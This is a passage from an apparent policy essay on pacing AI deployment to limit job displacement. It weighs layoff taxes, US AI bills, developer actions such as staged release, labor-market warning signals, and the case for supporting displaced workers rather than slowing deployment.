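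A token tax would also fall on a nurse who uses AI to write up notes, and a tax on replacing workers would require officials to decide which layoffs AI caused. US unemployment insurance taxes avoid both problems because they are generally higher for employers who lay off more people. Raising them for employers with the most layoffs would encourage firms to cut jobs through attrition instead, whatever the reason for the cuts. But it would not help graduates, and it could make firms more cautious about hiring.

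The three main AI bills in Congress deal with dangerous models and would affect jobs only indirectly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would let a federal AI office require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. That matters for jobs because states have gone further than Congress. In September, California barred employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone, although the governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI.

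President Trump is unlikely to sign strict limits on AI. Lau and colleagues quote his September pledge that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry, and Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He has accepted some safety measures, including an accord in which AI companies agreed to external audits. But he will probably be even less willing to regulate layoffs than dangerous models, so any effort to pace deployment in the next two years would have to come from states or companies.

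### What a company can do alone

**Staged release.** A developer could first sell an AI claims handler only to insurers that agree to redeploy their staff. Simply delaying the release would do much less. If Levy Yeyati's fast transition started six months later, every layoff would come six months later, and the peak would be just as high. A delay helps mainly if the developer announces it, so that people can save, retrain or look for other work.

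Modest increases in the price of AI would do little to slow the replacement of workers, because AI is often far cheaper than the person it replaces. If an employee costs $50,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $5,000, doubling the price of the software cuts the employer's saving from $45,000 to $40,000. A developer would have to charge close to a salary to make a real difference, and customers would then switch to a cheaper rival.

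**Product design.** Developers can build tools that help people do their jobs instead of doing the jobs for them. The pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in young people's employment suggests that this choice matters. But Anthropic reported in 2025 that its users were increasingly handing whole tasks to its AI.

**Advance notice.** A developer could tell the public which kinds of work its next models will probably be able to do, and could require large customers by contract to warn staff before replacing them. The requirement would be hard to enforce, since the developer cannot easily tell which layoffs its software caused. Forecasts can also frighten people whose jobs turn out to be safe, so a developer should say how confident it is and which occupations it expects to be affected.

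**Usage data.** Anthropic already publishes an index of how people use its models in different occupations. This data is available quickly and covers many employers, but it records tasks rather than layoffs, and each company has data only on its own customers. Windfall Trust criticizes OpenAI for measuring work by tokens, the units in which AI systems process text, because coding agents use more tokens per request without necessarily getting more done.

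The main objection to a developer acting alone is that rivals will make the sales it gives up. Suppose AI would displace 100,000 people, 40,000 of them through one developer's software. If that developer refuses to sell software that replaces whole jobs and 90% of the affected customers switch to a rival, it prevents 4,000 displacements, or 4% of the total, and loses most of those customers. The objection is strong where rivals' models are about as good. It is much weaker against publishing data, giving notice or training customers' staff, which cost a developer few sales. It also doesn't justify lobbying against rules that would bind rivals too.

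Developers could try to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that risky. A week after the September pledges, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown. A law would remove much of that risk. Rules for employers would also work whichever model they used, including a foreign one, but companies abroad could still undercut American firms that had to automate more slowly.

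### When to start slowing down

Anthropic would consider pacing AI deployment at about 10% unemployment, which is probably too late. In Davis and von Wachter's study, displaced men's losses had doubled by the time unemployment was above 8%. Unemployment can also stay low while many people lose their jobs. If 10 million Americans in a labor force of 170 million were displaced, half might find new jobs, while 2.6 million stopped looking and 2.4 million were still looking. Unemployment would then rise only from October's 4.1% to about 5.6%, close to the level Anthropic treats as normal.

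Something other than AI could also set off a 10% unemployment trigger. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, and AI caused neither. Death statistics would be an even worse trigger, because people whom pacing was meant to protect would already have died by the time deaths rose, and the increase could easily be too small to detect in national figures.

Windfall Trust suggests watching hiring and labor force participation instead. The table compares these with other signals that would usually give earlier or more specific warning. The ratings are rough judgments because no government has yet used any of these signals to pace automation.

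| Signal | Delay | Main weakness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of people under 25 in AI-exposed occupations, from payroll records | About a month | Interest rates and other trends also affect hiring | Good early warning, but weak on causes |
| Share of people on unemployment benefits who still claim after ten weeks | A few weeks | Most unemployed people receive no benefits | Good for experienced workers |
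| Share of displaced workers with a new job after six months, from state wage records | Nine months or more | Slow, and misses self-employed people | Best measure of how well workers are adjusting |
| Labor force participation at ages 25 to 54 | About a month | Small changes take months to stand out | Good for large changes |
| Layoff notices that mention AI | Available before the layoffs | Employers decide what to admit | Poor so far |
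| Developers' usage data | Days | Shows tasks, not lost jobs | Poor by itself |
| Repeated distress questionnaires for displaced workers | One or two months | Unhappy people may not reply | Untested, but the only direct measure of mental health |

Decisions about how fast to deploy AI should depend most on the second and third signals, because they show whether displaced workers are finding other jobs. Officials could compare AI-exposed occupations with the rest. If people are taking longer to find work in all occupations, a recession is the likely cause, but if this is happening only in exposed occupations, that would suggest AI is the cause. The comparison would fail if AI affected nearly every occupation at once, and a government would then have to rely on the overall figures.

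If a trigger imposed a strict rule at a known threshold, firms would have a reason to automate just before that point. A tax on layoffs that rose gradually as displaced workers took longer to find jobs would avoid this. The tax should also rise automatically, since Congress may be slow to act. Anthropic notes that the existing system for extending unemployment benefits often reacts late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

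### Pacing or support

The best argument for deploying AI quickly is that its gains could reach almost everyone, while pacing would delay them to protect a minority of workers. Faster growth increases tax revenue, so a country that automates quickly can afford better unemployment benefits, health insurance and public jobs. Slower deployment would also delay medical advances, and people would die as a result.

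Faster AI deployment might also create work. Fortune (2026) explains Amodei's reference to the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive and the price of a will falls from $1,000 to $100, many people who now have no will might buy one. But the same number of lawyers would keep their jobs only if people bought ten times as many wills, which is a lot to expect. Demand could grow that much for some services, but it will not for others.

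Windfall Trust reports an analysis by the expense-management firm Ramp and the data provider Revelio Labs in which companies that used AI heavily increased their total and early-career staff by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the heavy users may have taken business from competitors that then shrank, and their growth may have led them to buy more AI.

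Pacing also has drawbacks. It can prolong workers' fear of replacement, and a firm that shrinks by attrition hires fewer young people. Rules can protect established companies from new competitors. If AI keeps improving while a rule holds back its use, a sudden repeal could displace many people at once. Chan and colleagues' review suggests that pacing could also prolong the stigma of unemployment, which probably lasts longer when only some people lose their jobs.

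Where support for displaced workers exists, it is often a better tool than slower deployment. In Haywood and colleagues' model of the German coal industry, wage insurance reduced miners' losses far more than a later phase-out did. Support also doesn't keep useful technology from everyone else.

However, this argument depends on governments providing the support, and the United States has a poor record. Its program for workers displaced by trade stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022. Anthropic's 2025 list includes a similar program for workers displaced by automation, initially funded at about $700 million a year. At the peak of Levy Yeyati's slow transition, when about 4.4 million Americans would lose their jobs in a year, that would come to roughly $160 each. The program's designers expect its budget to grow with displacement, but money can't quickly produce trainers, therapists or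 suitable vacancies. Payments that arrive two years late would also miss the first year, when the closure studies find the sharpest rise in deaths.

Slowing AI deployment makes most sense as insurance in case support for displaced workers arrives late or never. A layoff tax that rises the longer displaced workers take to find new jobs would work this way, and its revenue could pay for their benefits and retraining. If displaced workers find good jobs quickly, as optimists expect, the tax would stay low and slow deployment very little.
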